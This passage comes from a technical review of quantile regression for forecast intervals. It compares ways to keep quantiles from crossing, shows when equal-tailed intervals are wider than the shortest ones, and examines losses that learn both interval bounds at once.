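| In sequence, lower bound first | 18 to 23.2 | 21.2 to 21.2 | 9.80 |
| In sequence, upper bound first | 16.8 to 22 | 18.8 to 18.8 | 9.80 |
| Joint fit with an order constraint | 17.4 to 22.6 | 20 to 20 | 9.62 |
| Separate fits, then sorted | 18 to 22 | 18.8 to 21.2 | 8.48 |

If the forecaster fits the lower bound first, it stays at 21.2 in heavy rain and the upper bound has to rise to meet it. If the upper bound is fitted first, they meet at 18.8 instead. The joint fit lets both bounds move, and they meet at 20.

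All three constrained fits score worse than the crossed lines they were meant to improve. A straight line can't rise at x = 2 without also rising at x = 1, so repairing the forecast for 5% of days widens the interval on the 70% of days when it was already too wide. Sorting changes only the heavy-rain forecast. The true quantiles score 7.2, so the model's form matters more here than how the forecaster enforces order.

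### One linear programme for all levels

*Noncrossing quantile regression curve estimation* (Bondell, Reich and Wang, 2010) estimates every level in a single linear programme, so there is no need to choose a starting level. The programme minimises the sum of the pinball losses while requiring each quantile to be at least as high as the quantile at the next lower level. Imposing this requirement separately at every observation would take n(K − 1) constraints for n observations and K levels, but Bondell and colleagues reduced this to K − 1.

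Scale each input so that it runs from 0 to 1. The gap between two neighbouring linear quantiles is then itself linear:

gap(x) = γ₀ + γ₁x₁ + … + γ_d x_d

Here γ₀ is the difference between the two intercepts, and each γⱼ is the difference between the two slopes on input j. To find the smallest gap, consider the inputs one at a time. An input with a positive γⱼ contributes least at xⱼ = 0, where it adds nothing. If γⱼ is negative, the input contributes least at xⱼ = 1, where it subtracts |γⱼ|. All the inputs can take these values at once, at one corner of the box of possible inputs, so the smallest gap is γ₀ minus the sizes of the negative slopes. The quantiles stay in order throughout the box exactly when

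γ₀ ≥ Σⱼ max(−γⱼ, 0)

If the condition holds, no point in the box has a negative gap. If it fails, the quantiles cross at that corner.

The earlier lines 2 + 0.5x and 6 + 0.3x, with x from 0 to 25, cross at x = 20, so they should fail the condition. They do, because their intercepts differ by 4 and their rescaled slopes by −5.

The problem stays linear because each γⱼ is written as a positive part minus a negative part, as the residuals were in the earlier programme. With 1,000 observations and 19 levels, this programme needs 18 order constraints, instead of the 18,000 needed to impose the order at every observation. Chang wanted 100 quantiles for 70,000 pupils and imposed the order at each pupil's scores, which required nearly seven million constraints.

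The shortcut can be too strict when inputs are correlated. Suppose the gap is 0.5 + 2x₁ − 2x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are temperatures at two nearby weather stations. The two readings are always close, so the gap stays near 0.5. But the condition fails because 0.5 is less than 2, which matters only at a corner of the box where one station is at its coldest and the other at its hottest. The constrained fit would have to change the coefficients to prevent a crossing that will never happen. The guarantee also holds only inside the box, so a record temperature can still produce crossed quantiles.

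Forecasters still use constraints of this kind. Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, used quantile regression at 50 levels to correct wind-speed forecasts for more than 9,000 weather stations, and added constraints to the linear programme to keep the quantiles from crossing.

### How much accuracy does the constraint add?

Constraining the quantiles to stay in order changes nothing when the separate fits are already in order, which becomes more common as the sample grows if the model is correct. Bondell and colleagues show that the constrained and separate estimators have the same large-sample behaviour under standard conditions. The constraint helps with small samples, many inputs and closely spaced quantile levels, where they report a significant improvement and attribute it to greater smoothness and stability across levels.

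Constraining the quantiles to stay in order should generally help when the linear model is correct. Near its minimum the loss is roughly quadratic, so the constrained fit is approximately the ordered fit closest to the separate one, with distance measured by the curvature of the loss. The true coefficients are also in order, so moving to the closest ordered fit cannot take the estimates further from them. This argument does not apply to the café's lines because no straight line matches the true quantiles.

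Keeping the quantiles in order may improve accuracy only slightly, however. With 100 observations and normal errors, the estimated 0.90 and 0.95 quantiles had about a 15% chance of crossing at an input two standard deviations from the average. By the same normal approximation, replacing crossed pairs with their average, a simple stand-in for the constrained fit, would reduce the combined mean squared error of the two estimates by about 4%. Composite quantile regression, which gives all the levels a common slope, would reduce the error of the 0.95 quantile at that input by about 60% with 19 levels, provided the true slopes are equal. Most of the potential gain in accuracy therefore comes from sharing information across levels.

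Szendrei and colleagues connect the two methods with a single setting, which they call α; here it is written as s, since α already stands for the miss rate. For each input, their constraint requires the quantiles to be in order from

x̄ − s(x̄ − min) to x̄ + s(max − x̄)

where x̄, min and max are the input's average, smallest and largest values. At s = 0 this range shrinks to the average input, where separate fits are always in order, so the result is ordinary quantile regression. At s = 1 it covers the range of the data, as in Bondell and colleagues' method. As s grows without limit, only parallel lines can satisfy the constraint, which gives composite quantile regression. If x runs from 0 to 15 with an average of 7.5, the lines 2 + 0.5x and 6 + 0.3x are acceptable at s = 1. At s = 2 the range extends to 22.5, beyond the point where they meet, and the fit would have to pull their slopes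 closer together.

The order constraint is therefore a mild form of shrinkage on the differences between slopes. Szendrei and colleagues chose s by cross-validation in a study of how household spending on gas and electricity relates to fruit and vegetable consumption in England. The best value was around 1 in seven of the nine regions, so pulling the slopes closer together than the order constraint requires brought little benefit. In forecasts of US economic growth from past growth and financial conditions, the adjustable constraint performed best in most cases.

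Some joint methods impose much more than order. Liu and Wu use kernel models, in which each quantile is an intercept plus a weighted sum of similarities to past observations:

Q(τ | x) = b_τ + Σᵢ w_τ,ᵢ K(xᵢ, x)

If the similarity K is never negative, the quantiles cannot cross when the intercept and every weight are at least as large at each higher level. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. With 40 observations and nine levels, it requires 328 constraints. In the paper's illustration with a sample of that size, the separate fits crossed badly and were poor at the 0.1 and 0.9 levels, while the joint fit came much closer to the true curves at every level. But the example is a single simulated sample, and its errors are independent of the input, so the true curves are parallel, which is the case where sharing information works best.

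A linear model can use the same idea if its inputs are never negative, by requiring that no coefficient falls as the quantile level rises. The interval between two quantiles can then widen but never narrow as an input increases. If demand becomes more predictable at high temperatures, the forecaster would have to know this in advance and reverse the temperature scale before fitting.

In Chang's comparison, which used 3,000 simulated test scores, 100 quantile levels and 20 repetitions, joint fitting was much less accurate than separate fitting. The root mean square error against the true quantiles was 3.56 points for the constrained joint fit and 1.12 for separate fits followed by sorting. Chang calls the difference a "validity tax" and considers it negligible beside a typical test's measurement error of 10 to 15 points.

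The order constraint is an unlikely cause of such a large difference, because the true quantiles in the simulation already satisfy it, with neighbouring quantiles at least 0.25 points apart. Chang's joint method also replaces the pinball loss with a smooth approximation and uses a different optimiser, which gradually increases a penalty on crossings. Either could have contributed to the error, and because the constraint, loss and optimiser all change at once, the comparison can't separate their effects.

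### Neural networks

The simplest joint network has one set of hidden layers and a separate output for each level. The hidden layers learn from all the levels, so information from the centre of the distribution can help estimate the tails. But nothing keeps the outputs in order, and the networks whose quantiles crossed on 88% of days in the stock-price test had this design.

A network can guarantee order by predicting the lowest quantile and then adding a positive increment for each higher level. Chang describes 2020 work by Zhou and colleagues that builds this running sum into the network. The softplus function, log(1 + eᶻ), can produce the increments because it is positive for any number z. Suppose the network's raw outputs for the 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 levels are 95, 2 and −1. Softplus turns 2 into 2.13 and −1 into 0.31, so the quantiles are 95, 97.13 and 97.44. The network's quantiles will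 be in order for every input, including inputs far from the training data.

Increments also change how the network learns. Raising one raises its own quantile and every quantile above it, so its slope is the sum of the slopes of their losses. If the outcome is 99, all three forecasts are too low, and separate outputs would have slopes of −0.1, −0.5 and −0.9. With increments, the slope for the lowest quantile is −(0.1 + 0.5 + 0.9) = −1.5, so a single high outcome initially pushes the 0.1 quantile up fifteen times as hard as its own loss would. Later steps have to correct this by adjusting the increments.

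In principle the destination is the same. If the network is flexible enough, the total loss is lowest when

Σⱼ₌ₖ (F(qⱼ) − τⱼ) = 0 for every level k

where the sum runs from level k to the highest level. Subtracting the condition for level k + 1 from the one for level k leaves F(qₖ) = τₖ, the usual condition for a quantile. With limited data or a short training run, though, an error in the lowest quantile carries over to all the others. Softplus has a further limitation, since its increments are never exactly zero. If a product sells nothing on 30% of days, its 0.1 and 0.2 quantiles are both zero, and the network can only approximate that.

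Another design takes the quantile level as an extra input, so one network can give any quantile the user asks for. Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz proposed this in 2019 under the name simultaneous quantile regression. Shen, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Nonparametric Estimation of Non-Crossing Quantile Regression Process with Deep ReQU Neural Networks*, draw a random level ξᵢ for each observation and minimise

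(1/n) Σᵢ [ρ_ξᵢ(yᵢ − f(xᵢ, ξᵢ)) + λ max(−∂f/∂τ, 0)]

where f is the network and the derivative is taken at (xᵢ, ξᵢ). The first term is the pinball loss at the random level. The true quantile function minimises its expected value however the forecaster draws the levels, so a forecaster who cares about the tails can draw more levels there. With uniform draws and 1,000 observations, only about ten levels would be above 0.99.

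The second term penalises crossing. It is zero where the forecast rises with the quantile level, and where the forecast falls, it increases with the steepness of the fall. True quantiles never fall as the level rises, so their penalty is zero, and a large λ does not in itself push a flexible network away from them. But the penalty applies only at the inputs and levels in the training sample, and even there a small fall can remain if it reduces the first term by more than it adds to the second. Shen and colleagues found their method competitive with or better than kernel quantile regression and quantile forests. Those are different kinds of model, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of learning the levels together.

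Shen and colleagues describe a 2022 method by Brando and colleagues that instead guarantees that the quantiles stay in order. Its network outputs the rate at which the quantile rises with the quantile level and restricts that rate to positive values. Integrating the rate gives the quantile function, but takes some extra numerical work that the penalty doesn't require.

| Method | Where the quantiles stay in order |
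|---|---|
| Shared hidden layers with one output per level | No guarantee |
| Level as an input, no penalty | No guarantee |
| Crossing penalty | Encouraged at the training points |
| Constraint at each observation | At those observations |
| Linear programme with K − 1 constraints | Throughout the range of the inputs |
| Lowest quantile plus positive increments | At every input, for the fitted levels |
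| Positive rate of increase, integrated | At every input and level |

### Boosted trees

Boosted trees usually grow one tree for each level in every round. Chapelle and colleagues grow a single tree per round and use it for all the levels:

1. Start each level at its quantile in the whole training sample.
2. Pick one level at random, and calculate the direction in which its pinball loss falls for each observation. This is τ if the outcome is above the forecast and −(1 − τ) if it is below.
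3. Fit one tree to these values by least squares.
4. Keep the tree's groups, and find the best shift for every level within each group. For the pinball loss, this is the τ quantile of that level's residuals in the group.
5. Add a small fraction of each shift to the forecasts, and repeat from step 2.

At the café with quiet and busy days, the 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles start at 14 and 26. Suppose the first round picks the 0.9 level. On quiet days every outcome is below 26, so the values average −0.1. On busy days a fifth of outcomes are above 26, so the average is 0.2 × 0.9 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.1. The tree therefore separates quiet days from busy ones. Step 4 then shifts the 0.9 quantile by −4.4 on quiet days and +2 on busy days, and the 0.1 quantile by +4.4 on quiet days and −2 on busy days, so the split found from the upper quantile also improves the lower one.

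Shared splits make crossing rarer but don't rule it out. After the first round, each group's forecasts are still in order, because each forecast is a weighted average of the overall quantile and the group's own quantile at that level. In later rounds, a tree can group observations whose current forecasts differ. At each level, all of these observations then get the same shift, which can make two levels cross where they were already close. Chapelle and colleagues therefore average crossed quantiles before constructing a full distribution.

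With enough rounds, the method can in principle produce any combination of forecasts that separate sets of trees can, because it can build up each quantile level independently. Chapelle and colleagues prove that it converges to the lowest loss the chosen type of model can reach, but their proof requires a smooth loss, and the pinball loss isn't smooth. In practice, training stops after a limited number of rounds, and they use the same stopping point for all levels, which they regard as useful regularisation.

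In the tests, fitting the quantiles together improved their ordering and the training speed, with little change in accuracy. On a dataset of baseball players' salaries, split in half 50 times, the method and XGBoost had similar test scores on every grid of up to 128 levels, but XGBoost took more than 50 times as long to train for 128 levels as for one. Their errors were also close on ten medical datasets with 50 levels. More elaborate rules for choosing the level in step 2 made no clear difference, even when the algorithm tried every level and kept the one that reduced the loss most.

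In Yao and Franklin's Californian data, using one set of trees for both bounds greatly improved the interval score with the unsmoothed pinball loss but made almost no difference when the loss was smoothed with a Laplace kernel. Sharing information should have improved both versions, so the main benefit of the shared trees seems more likely to be that they corrected poor splits the unsmoothed loss had produced when each bound had its own trees.

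Adding quantile levels does not seem to harm the shared trees. Chapelle and colleagues simulated 2,000 points scattered around up to three concentric circles, so the outcome could cluster around as many as six values for a given input. The estimated distributions improved as the number of levels rose to about 20, then stayed much the same.

### Pretrained forecasting models

A pretrained forecasting model is a single network trained on a large collection of time series, so all its quantiles share parameters. In Yu and colleagues' tests, Chronos, Moirai and Kronos took their quantiles from sorted simulations, which guarantees that the quantiles are in order. Other models, such as Toto 2.0, output quantiles directly. The tabular model TabICLv2 also outputs them directly but sorts them by default.

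Computing quantiles from simulated draws guarantees that they are in order but adds sampling noise, especially in the tails. With 100 draws from a standard normal distribution, the estimated 0.99 quantile has the standard error of 0.37 given earlier, even if the model's distribution is exactly right. A model that outputs quantiles directly avoids this noise but needs another way to keep them in order.

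At least one of the eight pretrained models in the stock-price test did not force its quantiles into order, yet crossing was rare in all of them. Sharing parameters across quantiles cannot explain this, because the small networks trained for each stock also shared parameters, and their quantiles crossed on most days. A more plausible explanation is that the pretrained models had much more training data, which reduces crossings caused by noise.

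### When joint fitting costs accuracy

An order constraint can move a quantile away from its stated level. In the rainy café, exactly 90% of outcomes fall at or below the separately fitted 0.9 line. The joint fit raises this to 91.5%, and fitting the lower bound first raises it to 93%. Dai, Kuosmanen and Zhou (2022), in *Non-crossing convex quantile regression*, raise this objection to order constraints in a method that economists use to estimate how output depends on inputs. The method assumes no particular formula, only that output rises with each input at a diminishing rate. For 130 American power plants, the separately fitted 0.15 and 0.25 quantiles crossed twice.

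As a remedy, they return to separate fits and add a penalty on the squared slopes of each curve. They raise the penalty from zero in steps of 0.01, using the same value at both quantile levels, until the two curves stop crossing. This must eventually work, because a large enough penalty makes both curves flat. In simulations with two to four inputs, the penalised fits were closer to the true quantiles than the constrained joint fits in every setting. With 499 observations, the penalised fits had a mean squared error between 30% and 66% lower.

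These results don't show that separate fitting is better than joint fitting. The joint fits had no penalty on their slopes, and without one, such a flexible method tends to fit noise. Dai and colleagues also left out samples in which the original fits had not crossed, so the comparison covers only cases where those fits had gone wrong. A joint fit with both the constraint and the penalty might have done as well or better. The results do suggest that crossing often resulted from overfitting, and that reducing overfitting helped more than forbidding crossing.

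Errors can also spread between levels. When a constraint stops two quantiles from crossing, the one with the flatter loss moves further, and the loss is flattest in the tails. For normal errors, if a noisy 0.99 quantile falls below the 0.90 quantile, making them equal at the lowest combined loss moves the 0.99 quantile across about 87% of the gap. This is sensible when noise caused the crossing, because the tail estimate is less reliable. But if the 0.90 quantile is wrong, perhaps because its model lacks an important input, the constraint pulls a good tail forecast towards a bad central one.

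The opposite risk is that training neglects the tails because the central quantiles dominate the total loss. Using Liu and Wu's weights or sampling the random levels less uniformly corrects for this. Neither helps if the tails depend on different inputs from the centre and the shared part of the model is too small to represent both.

A parametric distribution links the quantiles most tightly, and it can still forecast well. Kocsis and Baran compared their constrained quantile regression with a normal distribution cut off at zero, whose four parameters determine every quantile of the wind speed. The parametric forecasts were better on most measures, especially at short lead times. The two methods used different summaries of the original weather forecasts, so the advantage may not come only from having fewer parameters.

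Validation data can show whether fitting the quantiles together helps in a particular case. *Forecasting Multivariate Time Series under Predictive Heterogeneity* (Ma, López-Oriona and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar choice between one model for all time series and specialised models for groups of them. It keeps a specialised model only if its validation loss is no higher than the shared model's. A forecaster could apply the same rule to quantile levels by fitting each quantile both jointly and separately, then keeping the version with the lower pinball loss on held-out data. The forecaster would then sort the chosen quantiles, since quantiles from different models can cross.

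## Are intervals built from fixed quantiles wider than they need to be?

Even if both quantiles are exactly right, an equal-tailed interval can be wider than its coverage requires. Suppose a waiting time has an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. Its τ quantile is −ln(1 − τ), so the equal-tailed 90% interval runs from 0.051 to 2.996, a width of 2.94. This is 28% wider than the interval from 0 to the 0.9 quantile, 2.303, which also contains 90% of outcomes.

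The equal-tailed interval is wider because it omits the 5% of outcomes below 0.051, where they are densest, and includes the 5% between 2.303 and 2.996, where they are sparse. Omitting the first group shortens the interval by 0.05 units, while including the second lengthens it by 0.69.

### Where the shortest interval lies

If an interval with coverage 1−α starts at the β quantile, its width is

W(β) = Q(β + 1 − α) − Q(β)

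Raising β slightly moves both bounds up, each by the change in β divided by the density f at that bound. If a is the lower bound and b the upper,

W′(β) = 1/f(b) − 1/f(a)

The interval therefore narrows as β increases, as long as the density is higher at the upper bound than at the lower one. If the shortest interval starts at a level strictly between 0 and α, the density must be equal at both bounds, which is the condition Askanazi and colleagues give. The exponential density is always lower at the upper bound, so raising β widens the interval, and the shortest interval has β = 0.

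For a symmetric distribution with a single peak, the equal-tailed bounds are equally far from the centre and have the same density. Moving the interval to either side would exchange common outcomes for rarer ones, so the equal-tailed interval is also the shortest. These are 90% intervals for four distributions:

| Distribution | Equal-tailed | Shortest | Excess width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | −1.64 to 1.64 | −1.64 to 1.64 | 0% |
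| Exponential, mean 1 | 0.05 to 3.00 | 0 to 2.30 | 28% |
| Lognormal (the log is standard normal) | 0.19 to 5.18 | 0.04 to 3.61 | 39% |
| Pareto, P(Y > y) = 1/y for y ≥ 1 | 1.05 to 20 | 1 to 10 | 111% |

At higher coverage, the excess depends mostly on the tails. For the exponential distribution it is ln(2 − α), which never exceeds 0.69, so as a share of the shortest width it falls from 28% at 90% coverage to 15% at 99%. With a heavy upper tail, this share does not shrink toward zero. *Geometry of tail allocation in conformal prediction intervals* (Wang, 2026) considers tails where dividing the probability above the bound by some factor multiplies the bound by that factor to the power ξ. If the lower tail is negligible, halving the probability above the interval makes the interval about 2^ξ times as long. In the Pareto example ξ is 1, so the equal-tailed interval is about twice as long as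 necessary.

If both tails are heavy, moving misses from one side to the other shortens one end and lengthens the other. Let c be the share of α that the forecaster allows above the interval, and γ the size of the lower tail relative to the upper. At high coverage, the length is then proportional to

c^(−ξ) + γ(1 − c)^(−ξ)

Equal tails give the shortest interval only when γ = 1, but with a moderate imbalance the equal-tailed interval is only slightly longer. With ξ = 0.5 and a lower tail half the size of the upper one, it is 2% longer than the shortest interval.

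### Estimation error is a different problem

The 28% excess comes from fixing the levels at 0.05 and 0.95 in advance, not from fitting the two quantiles separately. With more data, the separately estimated bounds approach 0.051 and 2.996, and so do the bounds from a joint fit at the same levels.

Estimation error can make an interval either too wide or too narrow. With 100 exponential outcomes, the estimated width of the equal-tailed interval has a standard error of about 0.44, so an estimate of 2.5 or 3.4 would not be unusual. With 10,000 outcomes, the standard error falls to 0.044, but the interval is still about 0.64 wider than the shortest one. In a regression, fitting each quantile separately can increase this error because it estimates each slope from a single quantile level.

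These errors also add width if the forecaster corrects the coverage afterwards. For example, suppose the outcome is standard normal and both bounds of a 90% interval are 0.5 too high for half the inputs and 0.5 too low for the other half. The average width is still the correct 3.29, but coverage is only about 86%. To restore 90% coverage, the forecaster has to move each bound outwards by 0.19, which raises the average width by 12% to 3.68. Better estimates would remove this excess, but the exponential's 28% would remain until the forecaster changed the quantile levels.

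### Searching over pairs of levels

The direct remedy is to estimate quantiles at many levels, compute the width of the interval between every pair whose levels are 1−α apart, and keep the narrowest. This would find the shortest interval if the quantiles were exact, but with estimated quantiles it also favours pairs that look narrow only because of estimation error.

Suppose a forecaster has 30 draws of an outcome that is spread evenly over some range, and wants an interval that contains 28 of them. It can run from the lowest draw to the 28th, from the 2nd to the 29th, or from the 3rd to the highest. Always picking the middle interval covers 87.1% of new outcomes on average, as calculated earlier, while always picking the narrowest covers only 84.3%. Searching for the narrowest interval has no benefit here, because all true 90% intervals within the range of this distribution have the same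 width.

De Leon, Prado and Sansó (2026), in *Mean-Tilted Intervals*, compensate for searching for the shortest interval by requiring it to contain more of the draws. They choose the number so that, with a stated confidence, every interval containing that many draws has at least the intended coverage, including the shortest. The required number is the same for every continuous distribution, but the method applies to independent draws of one quantity, not to regression. It can also leave few intervals to choose from. With 30 draws from a uniform distribution, the narrowest interval containing 29 of them covers 88.7% on average, so a forecaster who wants at least 90% has to use the whole range.

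Pouplin and colleagues tested the search in regression, using neural networks on 12 datasets with a target coverage of 90%. They trained one type of network to learn only the 0.05 and 0.95 quantiles. They trained another to learn every level at once by simultaneous quantile regression, and used it to build both equal-tailed intervals and the narrowest ones. The last column counts the datasets on which each method had the narrowest intervals, including ties, among the five methods in the study.

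| Method | Coverage within 2.5 points of 90% | Average distance from 90% | Narrowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two fixed quantiles | 12 of 12 | 1.45 points | 8 of 12 |
| All quantiles, equal-tailed pair | 9 of 12 | 2.50 points | 0 of 12 |
| All quantiles, narrowest pair | 5 of 12 | 3.73 points | 1 of 12 |

The last two rows differ only in which pair the forecaster picks, so the drop from nine datasets to five is the effect of the search. Learning every quantile also seems to have hurt performance, since even the equal-tailed pair did worse than two fixed quantiles. The search rarely produced the narrowest intervals of the five methods, which suggests that any width it removed was usually less than the harder learning problem added.

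### A search that keeps its coverage

A forecaster can safely search for the quantile levels that give the narrowest interval if the interval is then calibrated on separate data. Wang fits the quantiles on one part of the data, uses a second part to find the split of α between the two tails that gives the narrowest average width, and uses a third to compute a separate conformal correction for each bound. Because the levels are chosen without the third part, the guarantees for coverage and for each side's miss rate still hold.

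Wang tested this on two very skewed outcomes: 24,944 French motor insurance claim totals and the final sizes of 72,685 American wildfires. The table gives averages over 20 random splits for 95% intervals, except in the last column, which gives the median ratio to the equal-tailed width.

| Data | Levels | Coverage | Outcomes below | Outcomes above | Relative width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | Equal-tailed | 95.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 1 |
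| Claims | Chosen by search | 95.1% | 0.02% | 4.9% | 0.61 |
| Wildfires | Equal-tailed | 97.7% | 0.4% | 1.9% | 1 |
| Wildfires | Chosen by search | 95.4% | 0.0% | 4.6% | 0.42 |

The claims intervals became 39% narrower with almost no change in coverage. The wildfire comparison somewhat overstates the benefit, because the equal-tailed intervals had higher coverage than required. In both cases the search selected the most uneven split between the tails available, which put nearly all the misses above the interval. Claims would exceed an insurer's upper bound about twice as often as with equal tails.

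Wang's method needs enough data for three separate parts. With m calibration observations, each bound needs a miss rate of at least 1/(m + 1), so a 95% interval with 39 calibration observations must split its misses evenly, 2.5% on each side. The method also uses the same split for every input. If some groups have a heavy upper tail and others an equally heavy lower tail, then at high coverage any split will make at least one group's intervals at least 2^ξ times as long as necessary.

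Intervals chosen for the smallest average width, with only average coverage controlled, also tend to cover too much where the spread is small and too little where it is large, according to *Boosted Conformal Prediction Intervals* (2024). At the café, the true 80% intervals have an average width of 9.6. Reporting 18 to 22 on quiet days and 14 to 26 on busy days also covers 80% overall, with an average width of 8, but it covers every quiet day and only 60% of busy days.

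Another approach is to estimate the whole density and keep the values where it is highest. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that conformal sets built this way approach the smallest possible size if the estimated density converges to the true one. When outcomes form two clusters, the set may be two separate ranges.

### Why no loss singles out the shortest interval

A forecaster would not need to search for the shortest interval if they could minimise a loss whose expected value was lowest at that interval. Askanazi and colleagues set out the requirements for such a loss, one of which is that an evaluator could calculate it without knowing which quantiles the forecaster had used. Brehmer and Gneiting proved that, for several broad classes of distributions, no loss is strictly consistent for the shortest interval.

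Two simple distributions illustrate their argument at 90% coverage. Distribution A spreads 90% of its probability evenly between 0 and 1, and the other 10% evenly between 2 and 5. Distribution B is the same, except that it spreads the 90% evenly between 0 and 2. The shortest 90% interval is 0 to 1 for A and 0 to 2 for B.

In a mixture of A and B, the outcome comes from B with probability λ and from A otherwise. As soon as λ exceeds zero, some of the 90% lies between 1 and 2, and the shortest interval jumps to [0, 2].

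An expected loss can't jump in this way. Let D(λ) be the expected loss from reporting 0 to 1 minus the expected loss from reporting 0 to 2. The expected loss under a mixture is the weighted average of the expected losses under its parts, so

D(λ) = (1 − λ)D(0) + λD(1)

A strictly consistent loss would need D(0) to be negative, because 0 to 1 is correct for A, and D(λ) to be positive for every λ above zero. But D is a straight line, so if it is negative at zero, it is also negative just above zero. For example, if D(0) = −1 and D(1) = 9, the interval from 0 to 1 has the lower expected loss until λ reaches 0.1. At λ = 0.05, a forecaster would therefore score better by reporting an interval that covers only 88%.

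Brehmer and Gneiting extend the result from these two distributions to any class that contains a distribution with a suitable gap beside its shortest interval, shifted and rescaled versions of that distribution, and their mixtures. They also prove it for counts with a single most likely value. *Forecast Evaluation of Quantiles, Prediction Intervals, and other Set-Valued Functionals* (Fissler, Frongillo and colleagues, 2019) shows that the result still holds when infinite losses are allowed, if the class includes every distribution with a bounded density.

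These proofs rely on distributions with gaps, so they do not cover densities that are positive everywhere, such as mixtures of normal distributions. Fissler and colleagues conjecture that no strictly consistent loss exists for a closely related class, but the question still appears to be open. The nearest later result concerns the mode, the point to which the shortest interval shrinks as its coverage falls towards zero. Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler (2021), in *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?*, prove that the mode has no strictly consistent loss even among continuous densities with a single peak. Their proof uses almost flat densities, for which moving the slight peak changes the mode but hardly changes any expected loss. The result does not establish whether a strictly consistent loss exists for the shortest interval with, say, 90% coverage.

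A suitable loss can exist for a narrower class of distributions. If every distribution is symmetric with a single peak, the interval score works because the shortest interval is the equal-tailed one. If every distribution starts at zero and its density falls steadily from there, as the exponential's does, the forecaster can fix the lower bound at zero and fit the upper one with the pinball loss at level 1−α. Without such knowledge of the distributions, no scoring rule always rewards an honest answer in a competition that asks for the shortest 90% interval. For the exponential distribution, the interval score gives the shortest interval a worse expected score (4.30) than the equal-tailed one (3.97).

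### The case for equal tails

Equal-tailed intervals have consistent losses, and they also have a known risk on each side, which is 5% for a 90% interval. The shortest 90% interval for the exponential waiting time leaves all 10% above its upper bound, so someone who used that bound to plan for long waits would see it exceeded twice as often as the equal-tailed one. For other distributions, the shortest interval would split the 10% differently, and a reader couldn't work out the split from the two bounds alone.

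An equal-tailed interval also stays equal-tailed when the outcome is put on another scale, such as logs, but a shortest interval may not stay shortest. In the lognormal example, the shortest 90% interval for the log runs from −1.64 to 1.64, which converts to 0.19 to 5.18 on the original scale. This is the equal-tailed interval, and it is 39% wider on that scale than the shortest interval, 0.04 to 3.61. In logs, however, the interval from 0.04 to 3.61 is 39% wider than the equal-tailed one. Whether the equal-tailed interval is wider than necessary therefore depends on whether the user cares about differences or ratios.

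Equal tails are a convention that suits users for whom misses on either side matter about equally. A grid operator that loses far more from a shortage than from a surplus would do better to use those costs to set the quantile level of each bound, as in the newsvendor problem, and accept the resulting width.

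## Does a loss that learns both bounds at once give better intervals?

Choosing the quantile levels in advance fixes what share of the misses falls on each side of the interval, and for a skewed outcome an equal split makes the interval wider than necessary. With several other losses, the forecaster specifies only the coverage, and the model learns where to place the interval. No loss can be relied on to find the shortest interval for every distribution, but one of these might still come closer than a pair of fixed quantiles.

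### Charging for width and for missed coverage

Khosravi and colleagues proposed the first well-known loss of this kind in 2011, under the name lower-upper bound estimation. One neural network outputs both bounds. In the form that Anand and colleagues give, with small corrections, the loss is

(average width / R) × (1 + γ e^(−η(c − (1 − α))))

where R is the range of the outcomes and c is the share of training outcomes inside their intervals. The switch γ is 1 if c is below 1−α and 0 otherwise, and η sets how severe the penalty is. With a target of 90% and η = 50, intervals that cover 85% have their average width multiplied by about 13.

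Because the two factors multiply, an interval with no width has a loss of zero, whatever its coverage. This is the lowest possible loss, so the optimiser must miss the minimum to produce a useful forecast. The coverage c is also hard to train on because it changes only when a bound passes an outcome. Its slope is therefore zero almost everywhere, and ordinary neural network training cannot use it. Khosravi and colleagues instead used simulated annealing, which tries random changes and sometimes accepts one that increases the loss. Later users turned to genetic algorithms and other searches that need no slope.

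Pearce and colleagues replaced the product with a sum in 2018. Their quality-driven loss is

average width of the intervals that contain their outcome + λ · n/(α(1 − α)) · max(0, 1 − α − c)²

for a batch of n observations. The penalty comes from treating the number of hits as a binomial count and approximating it with a normal distribution. Pouplin and colleagues object that this assumes independent misses and large batches, and that nobody has shown that the loss reaches the intended coverage.

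To make the coverage respond to small changes, Pearce and colleagues count each outcome as

σ(s(y − a)) × σ(s(b − y)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

and a and b are the lower and upper bounds. An outcome well inside the interval counts as nearly 1 and one well outside as nearly 0. The setting s has to be right. At s = 200, the value that Anand and colleagues chose in a simulation, an outcome 0.05 above the upper bound pulls on it thousands of times less than an outcome exactly on it. At a small s, outcomes outside the interval count as partly inside. In the simulation, the accuracy of the bounds depended heavily on s. Anand and colleagues also report that deep networks trained with this loss often failed because the loss stopped being a valid number. One possible cause is that the first term divides by the number of outcomes inside their intervals, which can be zero.

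An interval that misses the outcome also adds nothing to the first term, however wide the interval is. On one of Pouplin and colleagues' datasets, the quality-driven intervals had an average width of 1,077, compared with 0.41 for quantile regression. On another, they covered 62% of outcomes on average instead of 90%.

Even with perfect training, both losses would favour uneven coverage, because c is an average over the whole batch. At the café, the true 80% intervals have a quality-driven loss of 9.6. The narrower intervals from the previous section, which cover every quiet day but only 60% of busy ones, have a loss of 7.

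### Relaxed quantile regression

Pouplin and colleagues returned to a loss that scores one outcome at a time. Let

κ = (y − a)(y − b)

This product, κ, is negative when the outcome is between the bounds and positive when it is outside them. Relaxed quantile regression applies the pinball loss at level 1−α to κ, so the loss is (1 − α)κ outside the interval and α|κ| inside it. For an 80% interval from 10 to 30, an outcome of 20 gives a loss of 0.2 × 100 = 20, and an outcome of 35 gives a loss of 0.8 × 125 = 100.

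To find the best bounds, set the derivatives of the expected loss to zero. Since κ is zero at each bound, moving a bound past an outcome has no first-order effect, and the conditions are

(1 − α) E[Y − a] = E[(Y − a) 1{a ≤ Y ≤ b}]

(1 − α) E[Y − b] = E[(Y − b) 1{a ≤ Y ≤ b}]

Subtracting the second condition from the first gives (1 − α)(b − a) = (b − a) P(a ≤ Y ≤ b), so the interval has coverage of exactly 1 − α. Substituting this into either condition shows that the average outcome inside the interval equals the overall mean, so the average outcome outside it does too. The requirements on coverage and the mean together determine the interval, which is the equal-tailed interval when the distribution is symmetric with a single peak.

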